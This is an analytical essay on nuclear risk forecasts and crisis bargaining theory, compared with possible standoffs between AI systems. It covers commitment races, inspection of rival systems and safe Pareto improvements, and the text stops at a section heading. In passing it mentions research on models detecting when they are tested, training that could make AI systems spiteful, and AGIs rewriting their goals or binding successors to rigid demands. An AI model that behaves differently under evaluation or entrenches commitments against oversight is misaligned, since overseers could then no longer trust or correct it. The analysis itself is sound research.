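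In *Samotsvety Nuclear Risk Update October 2022*, seven forecasters put the chance of Russian nuclear use in Ukraine within a year at between 0.5 and 42 percent. If that happened, they put the chance of nuclear conflict spreading beyond Ukraine within the following year at between 0.001 and 40 percent, though the second-lowest estimate was 1.5 percent. One forecaster worried about multiplying such probabilities together, because nobody could say how leaders would behave once someone had broken the taboo on nuclear use.

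A check within the same forecast supports that worry. Multiplying the monthly probabilities for each step gave a 0.02 percent chance that a nuclear weapon would hit London. When asked directly about London in October alone, the same forecasters gave 0.066 percent. The chain started with nuclear use in Ukraine, so it left out routes such as a false alarm leading straight to a wider war.

In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) multiplied the probabilities of ten steps to get an estimate of 0.4 percent, and admitted that this kind of calculation is "almost fated to produce low odds". They warned against two mistakes that can also distort models of nuclear war: leaving out routes to the outcome and treating linked steps as independent.

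Multiplying probabilities can also produce a high estimate. In *Why I think there's a one in six chance of an imminent global nuclear war* (2022), the physicist Max Tegmark multiplied 30, 80 and 70 percent to get about 17 percent for a major nuclear war between the United States and Russia. Samotsvety's figure for the same month was 1.6 percent for any spread of nuclear conflict beyond Ukraine, a broader event that should have been more likely.

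### What the outcome can show

Russia did not use a nuclear weapon, but this outcome is a stronger test of some forecasts than of others. The table includes a crowd forecast from the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will Russia test or use a nuclear weapon in the next month?* (2022).

| Source | Event | Condition | Chance | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US intelligence | Russian nuclear use in Ukraine | Ukraine surrounds Russian troops at Kherson | 50% | Condition not met |
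| UnHerd | Hostile nuclear explosion in Europe within 30 days | Ukraine retakes Melitopol | 5.1% | Condition not met |
| UnHerd | The same, by April 30, 2023 | None | 9% | Did not happen |
| RAND Forecasting Initiative | Russian nuclear test or use, October 6 to November 6, 2022 | None | 7.7% | Did not happen |
| Samotsvety | Russian nuclear use in Ukraine within a year | None | 16% | Did not happen |
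| Metaculus | Full-scale US-Russian nuclear war before 2023 | None | 0.35% | Did not happen |

The Kherson estimate can't be scored, because Russian troops withdrew from the city in November 2022 without being surrounded. The warning may have helped to prevent the encirclement. Interfax-Ukraine's *USA forces AFU to allow 30,000-strong Russian group to quietly retreat* (2025) reports Woodward's claim that Washington made Ukraine let the troops leave because of the nuclear risk. If that is true, the estimate was useful whether or not it was accurate. It also means that the most frightening conditional forecasts may be the least likely to be tested, since people who believe them will try to prevent the condition.

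*Russian Officials Talk Nuclear War, U.S. Intelligence Says* (Bugos, 2022) reports that American officials disagreed at the time about what it meant that senior Russian officers and officials had discussed using tactical nuclear weapons. Acton doubts that even Putin knows what he would do if Ukraine tried to retake Crimea, and better intelligence could not remove that kind of uncertainty.

The unconditional forecasts can be checked against what happened, but the check is weak. The Samotsvety forecaster who gave a 42 percent chance of nuclear use within a year gave a 58 percent chance of no use, and the one who said 0.5 percent gave no use 99.5 percent. No nuclear weapon was used, which favors the second forecaster by only 1.7 to 1. This outcome is almost no evidence that Metaculus's 0.35 percent was accurate, since a forecast ten times as high would have fitted it nearly as well. The four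 forecasts also cover overlapping months of one war, so they are not four separate tests.

### What the disagreement means for AI standoffs

The Carnegie Endowment argues that estimates in its workshops varied because participants really disagreed about escalation, not because they forecast poorly. This is probably mostly right. Some participants struggled with conditional probabilities, and the long escalation ladder magnified their differences. But forecasts for Ukraine also varied widely on the single question of whether Russia would use a nuclear weapon, even though those forecasters were used to working with probabilities.

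Anyone estimating the chance that an AI standoff ends in catastrophe has less evidence than nuclear specialists do. Those specialists know roughly what the weapons do and who can order their use, and they have studied real crises for decades, but nobody has yet seen the kind of standoff Torges describes. The specialists' estimates of the conditional probability already differ by many factors of ten. Anyone borrowing one for AI would have to choose among them, then add the uncertainty about whether AI systems behave like governments.

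The risk can be substantial even when experts disagree widely about it. Suppose two experts seem equally credible, and one puts the chance of catastrophe in a standoff at 10 percent while the other puts it at one in a million. The geometric mean of their estimates is about 0.03 percent, but someone who gives each a 50 percent chance of being right should act on a probability of about 5 percent. Making the lower estimate a thousand times smaller would hardly change that result. Justifying a very low figure for AI would therefore require strong reasons to reject the experts who give high ones, not just an expert who gives a low one.

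## Crisis bargaining theory and how much of nuclear risk it explains

Forecasters disagree widely about escalation partly because they have so few crises to learn from. Political scientists instead ask why governments that dread a war would fight one. Crisis bargaining theory treats a crisis as a negotiation in which either side can stop talking and fight.

### Why costly wars happen

Suppose two states dispute 100 units of something, such as land. Each has an even chance of winning a war and taking all of it, and each would lose the equivalent of 10 units by fighting, win or lose. On average, each would gain 50 − 10 = 40 units from fighting. Both would prefer any split that gives each side more than 40 units to war, so the bargaining range runs from 40 to 60.

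*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) gives a similar example and proves the general result. Let p be the first side's chance of winning, and let a and b be the first and second sides' costs of war as fractions of the prize. Both sides prefer peace if the first side's share is between p − a and p + b. This range has width a + b, so it exists only because war is costly.

The proof assumes that the sides can divide the prize and that neither enjoys gambling for its own sake. Fearon thinks states can usually divide a prize, for example by paying each other or linking one dispute to another. The model also leaves out irrational leaders, and leaders who enjoy the benefits of a war while soldiers and civilians suffer the harm. Fearon considers such leaders very important in practice. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, applies the model to conflict between AI and humanity,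 but thinks it is no use when one side is vastly stronger, because that side has no reason to bargain.

If a deal is nearly always available, something must stop states from finding or keeping it. One obstacle is private information, meaning that each government knows things about its own strength and determination that the other does not. If each expects to win 80 percent of the time, each values war at 70 units, and no split of 100 units gives both sides at least 70. They could share their information, but each would get a better deal by exaggerating, so neither can simply believe the other.

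The other obstacle is a commitment problem, in which a promise isn't credible because the side making it would later gain by breaking it. Suppose one state will be strong enough next year to win 80 percent of the time. Whatever it promises now, it could then demand at least 70 units, leaving its rival at most 30. The rival would do better by fighting today, which gets it 40 on average. In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) traces preventive wars, preemptive attacks and some fights over strategic territory to the same cause, a large and rapid shift in power.

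### When war costs ten times the prize

Nuclear weapons greatly increase the damage each side would suffer in a war. If that damage is 1,000 units instead of 10, fighting is worth 50 − 1,000 = −950 to each side, and both would rather hand over all 100 units than fight. Overconfidence no longer removes the bargaining range, because even a state that was certain to win would end up with −900. It could still do so if a state thought it could destroy the other's weapons before they were launched, because that state would expect much less damage.

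How destructive a war is also affects whether it counts as a bargaining failure in Torges's sense, which requires every party to end up much worse off than under a deal. The winner of the less destructive war ends up with 90 units, more than any deal in the bargaining range would have given it. Only the loser ends up worse off than under a deal, even though the war was a bad gamble for both sides. The winner of the nuclear war ends up with −900 and the loser with −1,000, so any split would have been better for both. A large nuclear war between states that can both retaliate will therefore almost always be bad enough to count, but it is harder to say whether it happened because they failed to agree.

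The destructiveness of nuclear war also makes threats hard to believe. Ellsberg (1968), in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, observes that most threats are inherently implausible because carrying them out would hurt the person who made them. A government that demands 60 units and threatens nuclear war if it gets only 50 is threatening to lose about a thousand units over a difference of ten. Schram (2025), in *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance*, argues that a state would deliberately launch a strategic nuclear strike on a rival with a second-strike capability (the ability to retaliate after absorbing a first attack) only if its own existence were in danger.

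In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) describes "the threat that leaves something to chance". A government that can't credibly threaten to start a nuclear war can still do things that make one more likely, such as putting forces on alert or fighting a small conventional war. Neither side fully controls what happens next, so the other side may give way to escape the danger, even if it is sure that nobody wants a war.

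Schelling compares brinkmanship to a driver whose hitchhiker pulls a gun. The driver speeds up and refuses to slow down until the hitchhiker throws the gun out of the window. The threat works because driving fast is dangerous but probably not fatal. If the car were safe below sixty miles an hour and certain to crash at sixty, the driver would never reach sixty, and the hitchhiker would know it. The driver also has to accept some danger before the hitchhiker has time to respond, just as a government that uses brinkmanship exposes both countries to a real chance of war from the moment it begins.

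### How much risk a side will accept

Suppose that giving way would cost a side 20 units, and that nuclear war would leave it 1,000 units worse off than giving way. If it stands firm, there is a probability r of disaster, and otherwise the other side gives way. Standing firm is the better choice when:

20(1 − r) − 1,000r > 0, or r < 20/1,020

The threshold is about 2 percent. If the loss from disaster is only 100 units, the threshold rises to 20/120, or about 17 percent. Schelling derives the same formula in the form 1/(1 + X), where X is the loss divided by the amount at stake.

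The threatening side can also use the threshold to work out how much risk it must create to get its way, and it has good reason to create no more than that. Threats sometimes fail however large they are, perhaps because the message does not get through or because the other leader has lost control of the troops. Suppose this happens 10 percent of the time, and that the threatening side also stands to gain 20 units if the threat works and lose 1,000 if war follows. A threat that carries a 2 percent chance of war if it fails is worth 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 0.02 × 1,000 = 16 units on average. A threat of certain war is worth 18 − 100 = −82. The smaller threat is worth making, and it leads to war in 0.2 percent of crises.

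Brinkmanship is partly a problem of private information. Neither side knows how much the other cares, and both have reason to exaggerate, so taking risks is a way of finding out. If each side knew the other's threshold, there would often be no need to run any risk. For example, a side with 50 units at stake would accept a risk of nearly 5 percent, so a rival with only 20 at stake should give way at once.

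The total risk can also exceed what either side would have accepted at the start, because danger that a side has already survived no longer matters to its next decision. A side willing to accept a 2 percent risk will take another step with a 1 percent risk if it expects its rival to give way afterward. If it does this five times in a row, it will have run a total risk of 4.9 percent. Surviving each step should not reassure anyone much, since, as Schelling points out, surviving one round of Russian roulette does not show that the game is safe.

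The formula gives odd results for October 1962. If Kennedy believed that the chance of nuclear war was one in three, standing firm made sense only if the difference between winning and giving way was worth at least half as much as avoiding the war. At Bundy's odds of 1 in 100, it had to be worth only about a hundredth as much. Perhaps Kennedy did not fully believe the higher odds, or was thinking of a conventional war, or was not weighing the outcomes in this way. The model is consistent with all three explanations, and because it can fit almost any odds after the fact, it isn't much help in predicting them.

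### A risk that the parties partly choose

If leaders behave roughly as Schelling describes, the chance of war in a crisis, unlike the chance of an asteroid impact, depends on how much damage the war would do. In the example above, reducing the damage a disaster would do from 1,000 units to 100 raises the smallest effective threat from 2 to 17 percent, and raises the share of crises that end in disaster from 0.2 to 1.7 percent. The annual probability of nuclear war therefore partly reflects how much danger governments have been willing to accept to get what they wanted, and it would not stay the same if the weapons, the stakes or the leaders changed.

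Governments also choose how much risk to take when they make military plans. Powell (2015), in *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power*, models a trade-off in which using more force improves a state's position but makes escalation more likely. The challenger uses less force when the defender is more likely to be the side that cares more about the dispute. *Threading the Needle* (2025) applies the same trade-off to conventional threats against nuclear-armed states, and argues that a challenger needs a plan that can succeed without escalating further than the challenger wants.

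Schram finds that more force can sometimes make nuclear war less likely. In this model a conventional war can turn nuclear at any moment, at a constant rate n, so long wars are more dangerous than short ones. Wars between evenly matched armies last longest. If the defender's chance of winning is p, the chance that the war ends in a nuclear exchange is:

n / (n + α/(p(1 − p)))

Here α sets how quickly wars end by conventional means. If n is 0.1 and α is 1, an even fight turns nuclear 2.4 percent of the time. If the defender is strong enough to win nine times out of ten, this falls to 0.9 percent. Schram thinks this may help explain why the Soviet Union crushed the Hungarian uprising of 1956 so forcefully, since a slower campaign would have left the West more time to get involved. The result assumes that a stronger first blow is not itself more likely to provoke a nuclear response, a possibility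 Schram leaves for later research. Powell and Schram disagree about how more force affects the risk, but in both models the risk depends on what governments decide.

Leaders can only choose the risks they know about. Kennedy did not know about the Soviet nuclear torpedoes or battlefield nuclear weapons, so the danger he accepted was probably smaller than the one he faced. Leaders also choose which crises to enter. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) lists selection effects as one difficulty in studying crises. The record mostly contains confrontations that at least one government thought were worth the risk, and omits those that everyone avoided as too dangerous. An escalation rate taken from the record may therefore be too low for a dispute that neither side can avoid.

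### How much of nuclear risk is failed bargaining

Some nuclear wars would have little to do with negotiation, so the annual probability of nuclear war overstates how often bargaining fails. The 2024 survey by Williams and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much. They asked respondents how likely each kind of nuclear explosion was by 2030, excluding tests, and how knowing that it would happen would change their forecast of a nuclear catastrophe by 2045.

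| Kind of explosion | Experts: chance by 2030 | Experts: catastrophe forecast multiplied by | Superforecasters: chance by 2030 | Superforecasters: catastrophe forecast multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate | 1.0% | 4 | 0.5% | 6.7 |
| Inadvertent | 1.3% | 3 | 0.1% | 3 |
| Accidental | 1.0% | 1 | 0.05% | 1 |

These are medians, and individual answers varied widely. For a deliberate explosion, the middle half of the experts' answers ran from 0.1 to 10 percent. Williams and colleagues also warn that the multipliers are not estimates of cause and effect. A deliberate nuclear attack would raise a forecaster's estimate partly because it would show that relations between the countries were already terrible.

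Multiplying an event's chance by its multiplier gives the share of the catastrophe forecast that falls in futures where the event happens. For the experts, that share is 4 percent for deliberate explosions and 3.9 percent for inadvertent ones. Both look too low, because every nuclear catastrophe involves an explosion and about a quarter of the risk would fall before 2030 if it were spread evenly over the 21 years. The experts may have expected the 2030s to be more dangerous, or multiplying medians from separate questions may give unreliable results.

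The ratio of deliberate to inadvertent war may be more useful than the totals. Accidental war can be left out, since its multiplier is 1. Of what remains, deliberate attacks account for about half in the experts' answers and 92 percent in the superforecasters'. The 2022 Metaculus panel leaned toward a false alarm or accident instead. The experts' 1.3 percent for an inadvertent explosion comes to about 0.24 percent a year for the whole world, while Barrett and colleagues had a median of 0.9 percent a year for the United States and Russia alone. The split between deliberate and inadvertent war is therefore nearly as uncertain as the total.

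Most of the deliberate attacks that forecasters worry about would grow out of a dispute between states, and Fearon's argument implies that there would usually have been a deal that both states preferred to war. Not every deliberate attack is a failed bargain, however. A terrorist group might want the explosion itself, and a dictator about to lose power might have nothing left to bargain for.

False alarms are harder to classify. When a computer chip fails in a calm month, there is no dispute to settle, and calling the resulting alarm a bargaining failure seems to make the term too broad to be useful. The argument for doing so is that missiles are ready to launch within minutes partly because the two countries have never agreed to do otherwise. That could be a commitment problem, since either side might cheat. But by the same reasoning, almost any accident with a weapon is a bargaining failure,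 because someone could have agreed not to build the weapon.

Crisis bargaining theory has a much better claim to explain the risk from false alarms during a crisis. Schelling argues that inadvertent war becomes more likely as tension rises, and that this danger is part of how each side pressures the other. A chip that sets off a false warning might have failed anyway, but the dispute put the bombers on alert and made the warning believable. About half of the mean risk in Barrett and colleagues' model comes from crises, and nearly all of that half would disappear without crises.

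When a crisis leads to a war that neither leader chose, it seems fair to call the war partly a bargaining failure, even if the bargaining was going well when it started. If the Soviet submarine B-59 had fired its torpedo the day before the 1962 settlement, it would be strange to blame the war only on Kennedy and Khrushchev's failure to agree, since they would have run out of time through bad luck. But they had also taken a risk together for twelve days, and an earlier deal would have ended it.

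In *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* (2023), Pauly and McDermott argue that Schelling's theory leaves too much to luck, because it treats war as something that happens to leaders when someone usually has to decide to launch. Kennedy did not control the missile crew that shot down the U-2 over Cuba, but he chose not to retaliate. Anger, fear and humiliation affect such choices in ways a rival can't predict, so a threat can leave something to chance even when leaders keep full control of their weapons. If they are right, the final step toward war depends heavily on human psychology. Bargaining theory can explain why leaders would accept a 2 percent risk, but it can't be used to estimate that risk, because it takes as given the chance that a particular alert or blockade leads to war.

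Still, the survey answers allow a rough range. If only deliberate attacks count as failed bargaining, it accounts for about half of the experts' risk. If half of the inadvertent attacks also count, to represent false alarms in crises, the share rises to about three quarters. The superforecasters' shares are 92 and 96 percent. The experts put the risk of a catastrophe that kills more than 10 million people at 0.24 percent a year, so their shares imply a risk of 0.12 to 0.18 percent a year for one caused by failed bargaining. The choice of definition therefore matters less than the choice of forecasters, since the superforecasters' total was only a fifth of the experts'.

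## Information and commitment: AI systems compared with nuclear states

Torges thinks Kennedy and Khrushchev could still have failed to agree in 1962 even if both had been superintelligent. Greater intelligence might help two negotiators find every deal that both would prefer to war, but it would not necessarily make them choose the same deal or agree on whether a threat was a bluff.

### Different ideas of a fair deal

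Torges's concert game shows why choosing the same deal can be hard. Suppose the two friends get the payoffs below, with the Bach lover's listed first.

| | Stravinsky lover goes to Bach | Stravinsky lover goes to Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| Bach lover goes to Bach | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Bach lover goes to Stravinsky | 0, 0 | 1, 5 |

Both friends would rather attend either concert together than go to separate ones. Bach is the more equal choice, but Stravinsky gives the larger total, 6 against 5. If the Bach lover insists on equality and the Stravinsky lover insists on the larger total, they go to separate concerts. The same happens if both are generous and each applies the standard that favors the other, so they can end up apart even when neither is selfish.

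Torges imagines two AI systems bargaining over territory. One proposes a division, and if the other refuses, they go to war. The second system might still refuse a bad offer, because a system known to accept anything would invite bad offers. Its developers could have given it a rule against unfair deals, or it could have learned one in training or by imitating people.

People also disagree about what is fair. Torges cites experiments with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and neither gets any if the other refuses. Average offers by Western university students were usually 42 to 48 percent, but averages in fifteen small-scale societies ranged from 25 to 57 percent.

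The leaders of nuclear states at least share an evolutionary history and, increasingly, a culture. They also have what Goldstein calls focal points, obvious stopping places that each side expects the other to respect, such as a coastline or the line between conventional and nuclear weapons. Goldstein argues that a war between AI and humanity would lack many of these, since AI systems may have no cities or civilians for humans to spare in return. The argument applies only partly to a standoff between two AI systems, which would be more alike. Both would probably depend on data centers, for example, and could agree not to attack them. But without past conflicts to go by, neither could be sure that the other recognized the same limit.

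This difference probably makes a standoff between independently developed AI systems more dangerous than one between governments. Systems with similar training may be safer, because training tends to reward a system for reaching agreement with the kinds of counterparts it meets during training. But Torges notes that even then, random differences at the start of training can lead to incompatible rules.

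### Different guesses about a bluff

Two systems with different priors can also see the same evidence and disagree about whether a threat is real. In the earlier brinkmanship example, a side should give way if it thinks standing firm carries more than about a 2 percent chance of war.

Suppose the threat is real, and the threatened system sees a military move that is three times as likely if the threat is real as if it is a bluff. A system that initially put the probability of a real threat at 1 percent should raise it to 2.9 percent and give way. One that started at 0.5 percent should raise it to 1.5 percent and stand firm, which leads to war even though neither system has reasoned badly.

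Governments also have the problem of differing priors. Kennedy and his advisers had much the same information in October 1962, yet their estimates of the chance of war ranged from almost zero to one in two. Torges suggests that an AI system's priors could depend on the random starting values of its neural network or on the opponents it met in training. More evidence might not resolve disagreements between systems, since many different models of a rival can fit the same behavior. It is hard to say whether AI systems would disagree more than people do, but a system with unusual priors might have no skeptical advisers to challenge it.

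Torges argues that nothing guarantees training will select for the kind of reasoning that might lead very capable systems to notice both problems and arrive at a shared standard. Any standard or prior would also favor one system over the other, so the systems would have to bargain over which to use. That bargain could fail for the same reasons as the original one, and settling the disagreement would require yet another standard.

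This argument shows that agreement is not guaranteed, but agreement may still be likely. The two friends could toss a coin, even if one preferred another method. And if war would do ten times as much damage as the disputed prize is worth, accepting even an unfavorable standard is better than fighting. A system would hold out only if it could not abandon its own standard or expected the other to give way first. The danger therefore depends heavily on how firmly each side has committed itself and what it knows about the other's commitments.

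### What rivals can find out about each other

Clifton's post *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human abilities or better. It gives three main reasons why two rational AI systems might fight even though both would prefer another outcome. They may keep private information from each other, they may be unable to make binding promises, or they may make commitments that clash. Clifton believes this list is complete apart from a few implausible cases.

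Governments can count each other's missiles and sometimes let inspectors in, but they have no reliable way to show what they are willing to do. In 1962, American officials did not know that Soviet troops in Cuba had battlefield nuclear weapons. Even if they had known, they could not have learned from an inspection whether the troops would fire them.

AI systems might be able to show each other more than nuclear states can. Clifton suggests that each system could let the other examine a copy of it until satisfied about what commitments it had made. Such inspections could work even when full disclosure would be dangerous. Suppose one system has a secret weapon that gives it a 70 percent chance of winning a war, but showing the weapon would reveal how to defeat it. The two systems could send copies to inspect each other in private and report back only the 70 percent figure. They could then settle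 the dispute with a lottery that gives the stronger side a 70 percent chance of the prize.

Sometimes the ability to prove their strength is enough to lead all systems to disclose it. The strongest systems would have good reason to prove their strength, and then so would the next strongest, until others would assume that any system that stayed silent was weak. This doesn't work if a system can't prove its strength without also revealing how to exploit it, which is why Clifton proposes the copies.

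Nobody can yet inspect a model this thoroughly. Goldstein points out that AI systems develop their plans in training rather than following ones developers wrote, so people have little insight into how a system will pursue its goals. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk published by FAR.AI, describes one team's move to a more pragmatic approach to interpretability, the study of how models work inside. The talk's examples include Anthropic's work on whether a model can tell when researchers are testing it.

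A rival would need better tools than a developer does. A developer examines its own models, whereas a rival might be given a system that had been prepared for inspection or a copy that differed from the one in use. Small error rates would also matter because so much is at stake. Suppose a system puts the chance that a threat is real at 50 percent, and a tool that is right 95 percent of the time then indicates a bluff. There is still a 5 percent chance that the threat is real, well above the 2 percent threshold beyond which giving way is the better choice.

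Clifton also doubts that inspection would always be possible. A large AI civilization's willingness to fight might depend on so many factors that the only way to learn it would be to run simulations that require a lot of computing power. Early systems might be able to start a destructive conflict before they can examine each other or design more transparent successors. A developer in a close race might also not want to spend time on transparency if it meant falling behind.

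### How hard AI power is to measure

Goldstein expects AI to make information problems worse. An AI system's test scores don't show how likely it is to win a war. Military planners know a lot about conventional weapons and how much each country has spent on them, but a conflict over computers and networks would give them little history to learn from. AI systems can also behave unexpectedly outside the settings where developers tested them. Because AI capabilities are so uncertain, bluffing might work unusually well.

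Most of these points apply to conflict between two AI systems as well as between AI and humanity, but some depend on how different people and machines are. Goldstein worries, for example, that biological weapons may be useless against AI, and that people who see AI systems as docile servants will overestimate their own chance of victory. Two AI systems would have less reason to misjudge each other in these ways. They might also analyze evidence more similarly, though Torges's argument about priors is a reason not to assume so.

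As with nuclear war, disagreement about who would win is less dangerous when fighting would ruin both sides. In the standoffs most like the Cold War, disagreement about who will back down is the bigger worry.

Reliable inspection would make private information less dangerous in AI standoffs than in nuclear ones. Without inspection, it could be more dangerous, because AI systems would have neither the nuclear states' experience of one another nor a good way to measure each other's strength.

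### Promises that bind

Nuclear states have no higher authority to make them keep their promises. AI systems might be able to make promises that enforce themselves. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) explains a simple case based on the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by cheating whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual cooperation to mutual cheating. Suppose each side must submit a program that can read the other side's program before it acts. Both submit the same program, which cooperates if the other program is identical to it and cheats otherwise. Neither side can gain by submitting a different program, because the other side's program would then cheat.

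Clifton suggests that two AI systems could jointly build a successor whose goal is to carry out their treaty. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) argue in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* that an AGI might change its own goals to get better at promising, threatening and bargaining. A promise is easier to believe from a system whose goals include keeping it, but only if other systems can observe those goals at least in part.

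Binding promises would be especially useful when power is shifting. In the earlier example, the rival of a rising state did better by fighting at once than by trusting the rising state's promises. If the rising state could bind itself to leave the rival 40 units next year, as much as the rival could expect from fighting now, the rival would gain nothing by fighting immediately.

Preventive attacks have already happened in the nuclear age. Goldstein cites Israel's 1981 bombing of an Iraqi reactor, which aimed to stop Iraq from getting nuclear weapons. Goldstein expects AI power to grow faster and less evenly, because developers keep adding computing power and data, new abilities can appear suddenly, and AI systems may help improve themselves. If power shifts gradually, rivals may be able to renegotiate as they go, so sudden jumps are particularly dangerous.

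The gap in capability between two AI systems matters more than how fast each one improves. If both become ten times as capable, their chances of beating each other may hardly change. If only one has a breakthrough, the other may want to strike before it falls further behind. A treaty limiting self-improvement could help, but Goldstein warns that any deal that allows some self-improvement also allows some shift in power. The two sides would probably also need a binding promise about how to share the gains.

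### Commitment races

The ability to make binding promises can also cause wars. A system that locks in a large demand before its rival does can leave the rival with a choice between accepting a small share and fighting. Each side therefore has a reason to commit first, and writers on AI conflict call the resulting competition a commitment race.

In April 2026, the Center on Long-Term Risk published a research agenda with an example of how commitments could go wrong. Two AI systems can each bind a successor to demand 60 percent of some resource, but neither can immediately check what the other has done. Both might lock in the demand before either learns that the other has done so.

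Suppose they are disputing 100 units and war is worth −950 to each, as in the earlier nuclear example. If neither commits, they split the prize evenly. If only one locks in a demand for 60, the other accepts 40. If both do, they fight. Let q be the chance, in one system's view, that the other will lock in its demand. Committing is the better choice when:

60(1 − q) − 950q > 50(1 − q) + 40q, or q < 1%

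A system that is 99.5 percent sure its rival will hold back should therefore commit. If both systems are that sure, both commit and war is certain.

This small deterrent disappears when war is less destructive. If fighting were worth 40 units to each side, as in the earlier example of an ordinary war, a system that committed could never do worse than one that held back. Highly destructive weapons therefore make rash commitments less attractive, but they don't prevent disasters between systems that misjudge each other.

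Game theorists often assume equilibrium, meaning that each system has judged the other's strategy correctly. In one equilibrium of this game, each system commits 1 percent of the time, and they fight once in 10,000 standoffs. But rational systems can guess wrong, and the chance of war can then be anything up to 100 percent. A 2026 post listed on the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* page argues that assuming equilibrium is confused and hinders work on AI bargaining.

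Leaders of nuclear states have been able to change their minds. After Soviet forces shot down a U-2 over Cuba, Kennedy dropped the plan to attack the missile site. An AI system bound to that plan would have attacked. But a binding threat might also have deterred the Soviets from firing at the plane, if Soviet leaders and the missile crew had known about it in advance.

Clifton warns that making AI promises slightly more believable could increase the total harm from conflict, because it could encourage systems to make more threats. One partial solution is to make commitments conditional. For example, two systems could agree that if their demands clash, they will try a second bargaining procedure, and then a third if the second fails. But they would have to agree to this before either committed to a demand that ruled it out.

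AI systems could also differ from governments in what they want. Nuclear leaders have generally dreaded nuclear war, but Clifton describes how training might produce systems that are spiteful or unforgiving. If developers select the systems that score highest relative to their opponents, a system can benefit from harming an opponent even if its own score falls somewhat. Such preferences would make war seem less bad to these systems and leave fewer deals that both sides preferred to war. They would make AI conflict more dangerous even if both systems could inspect each other and make binding promises.

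### Making a failed threat less destructive

Oesterheld and Conitzer proposed the safe Pareto improvement as a way to limit the damage when demands clash. It is a change to how a game is played that leaves no player worse off, however the players would have behaved without it. The players do not need to agree on what is fair or how likely war is.

In one example, two countries called Aliceland and Bobbesia both want an oil-rich desert. Each has a commission of experts decide whether to demand the desert or let the other side have it. Each country can also raise an army, and without an agreement both will, because an unarmed country is open to invasion. The table gives Aliceland's payoff first.

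| Choices | If both have armies | If neither has an army | What the commissions are told to assume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both demand the desert | −5, −5 | 1, 1 | −5, −5 |
| Only Aliceland demands it | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only Bobbesia demands it | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Neither demands it | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The two parliaments agree in advance that neither will raise an army. They also tell their commissions to treat a clash of demands as if it were as bad as war. The commissions then face the same choices with the same payoffs as before, so they should make the same demands. If both demand the desert, each country actually gets 1 instead of −5, and every other outcome is as good as before.

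The agreement works only if the commissions treat a harmless clash as a disaster. A commission that secretly used the true payoffs would always demand the desert, because it would get 2 instead of 1 if the other side held back, and 1 instead of 0 if the other side demanded the desert too. Each parliament therefore needs to know how the other's commission makes decisions. That might be possible if the commissions were AI systems that both sides could inspect.

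Human governments would find this much harder. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) note that such transparency seems out of reach when people make the decisions, so they look for promises that outsiders can check afterward. In their example, two countries dispute a seaway, and a naval clash would cost each of them 10. They agree to write down their moves first and let the result determine what they do. If both write that they will send their navies, they hold a lottery with a 5 in 8 chance of a real clash and a 3 in 8 chance of a peaceful settlement worth 2 to each, which raises each side's average payoff from −10 to −5.5. Other adjustments improve the remaining outcomes so that the new game has the same incentives as the old one.

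The lottery would prevent three eighths of the clashes, whereas the agreement about the desert would prevent every war. The lottery also depends on both countries going through with the fight if they lose it. A court or concern for reputation might be enough to enforce a commercial contract of this kind, but it is hard to imagine two governments starting a nuclear war because they lost a lottery. AI systems may be better able than governments to make such commitments if they can understand and verify each other's decisions.

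The Center on Long-Term Risk describes another version, in which two AI systems bargain as usual but agree to honor the result of a simulated war if they fail to reach a deal. A system could also adopt a surrogate goal, a new goal that it cares about slightly more than its real one. The hope is that rivals will threaten the new goal instead, so that carrying out a threat does little real harm. Clifton's example is a threat to simulate clouds.

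All of these schemes aim to reduce the harm from failed bargains rather than their frequency. If they worked perfectly, AI systems might fail to agree as often as before but have far fewer catastrophes. An estimate of the danger from AI based on how often nuclear states fail to agree would then be far too high.

An AI system might refuse to take part, however, for fear that its rival will make bolder demands once failure does less damage. In the Center's example, a system demands 60 percent because it expects the scheme to protect it, but would have demanded only 50 percent had it known the other side would refuse to join. If the other side does refuse, the prospect of the scheme has made war more likely. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) studies programs that renegotiate when their original plans would clash.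 It identifies conditions under which each side would want to use such a program, but each must be able to check how the other would have acted in other circumstances.

The two sides may also want different improvements. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) gives an example based on Chicken, in which two drivers speed toward each other and each hopes the other will swerve. In a crash, each player originally loses 9, and the paper's scheme cuts this to 2. In a less symmetrical version, the best scheme the paper allows cuts one player's loss from 9 to 6 and does nothing for the other, who has little reason to sign up. The paper also tests several kinds of scheme on randomly generated games. Improvements could be found much more often when the players could pay each other, but agreeing on one tended to be harder. The players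 then face Torges's problem of choosing between fair deals again, although failing to agree on an improvement leaves them no worse off than in the original game.

The Center on Long-Term Risk thinks advanced AI systems will probably use safe Pareto improvements without special encouragement, but it worries that developers or early AI systems will accidentally rule them out. For example, a developer might sensibly forbid an AI system to change its values without human approval. If a war then killed everyone who could give approval, the system could not adopt a surrogate goal to protect itself from further threats. The Center reports that the models it has tried are mostly poor at reasoning about safe Pareto improvements, and it plans to test whether current models recommend commitments that would rule them out.

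## Retaliation, speed and numbers: AI systems compared with nuclear states

Inspections and binding promises take time to arrange, and an AI system that could win outright by attacking first might not wait for them. Nuclear states rarely have that option against each other. The United States and Russia keep some missiles on submarines that are very hard to find, so neither can expect to destroy all the other's weapons at once. Many strategists think this ability to retaliate after an attack, called second-strike capability, is the main reason the two have never fought a nuclear war, though luck may have helped.

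### What happens without retaliation

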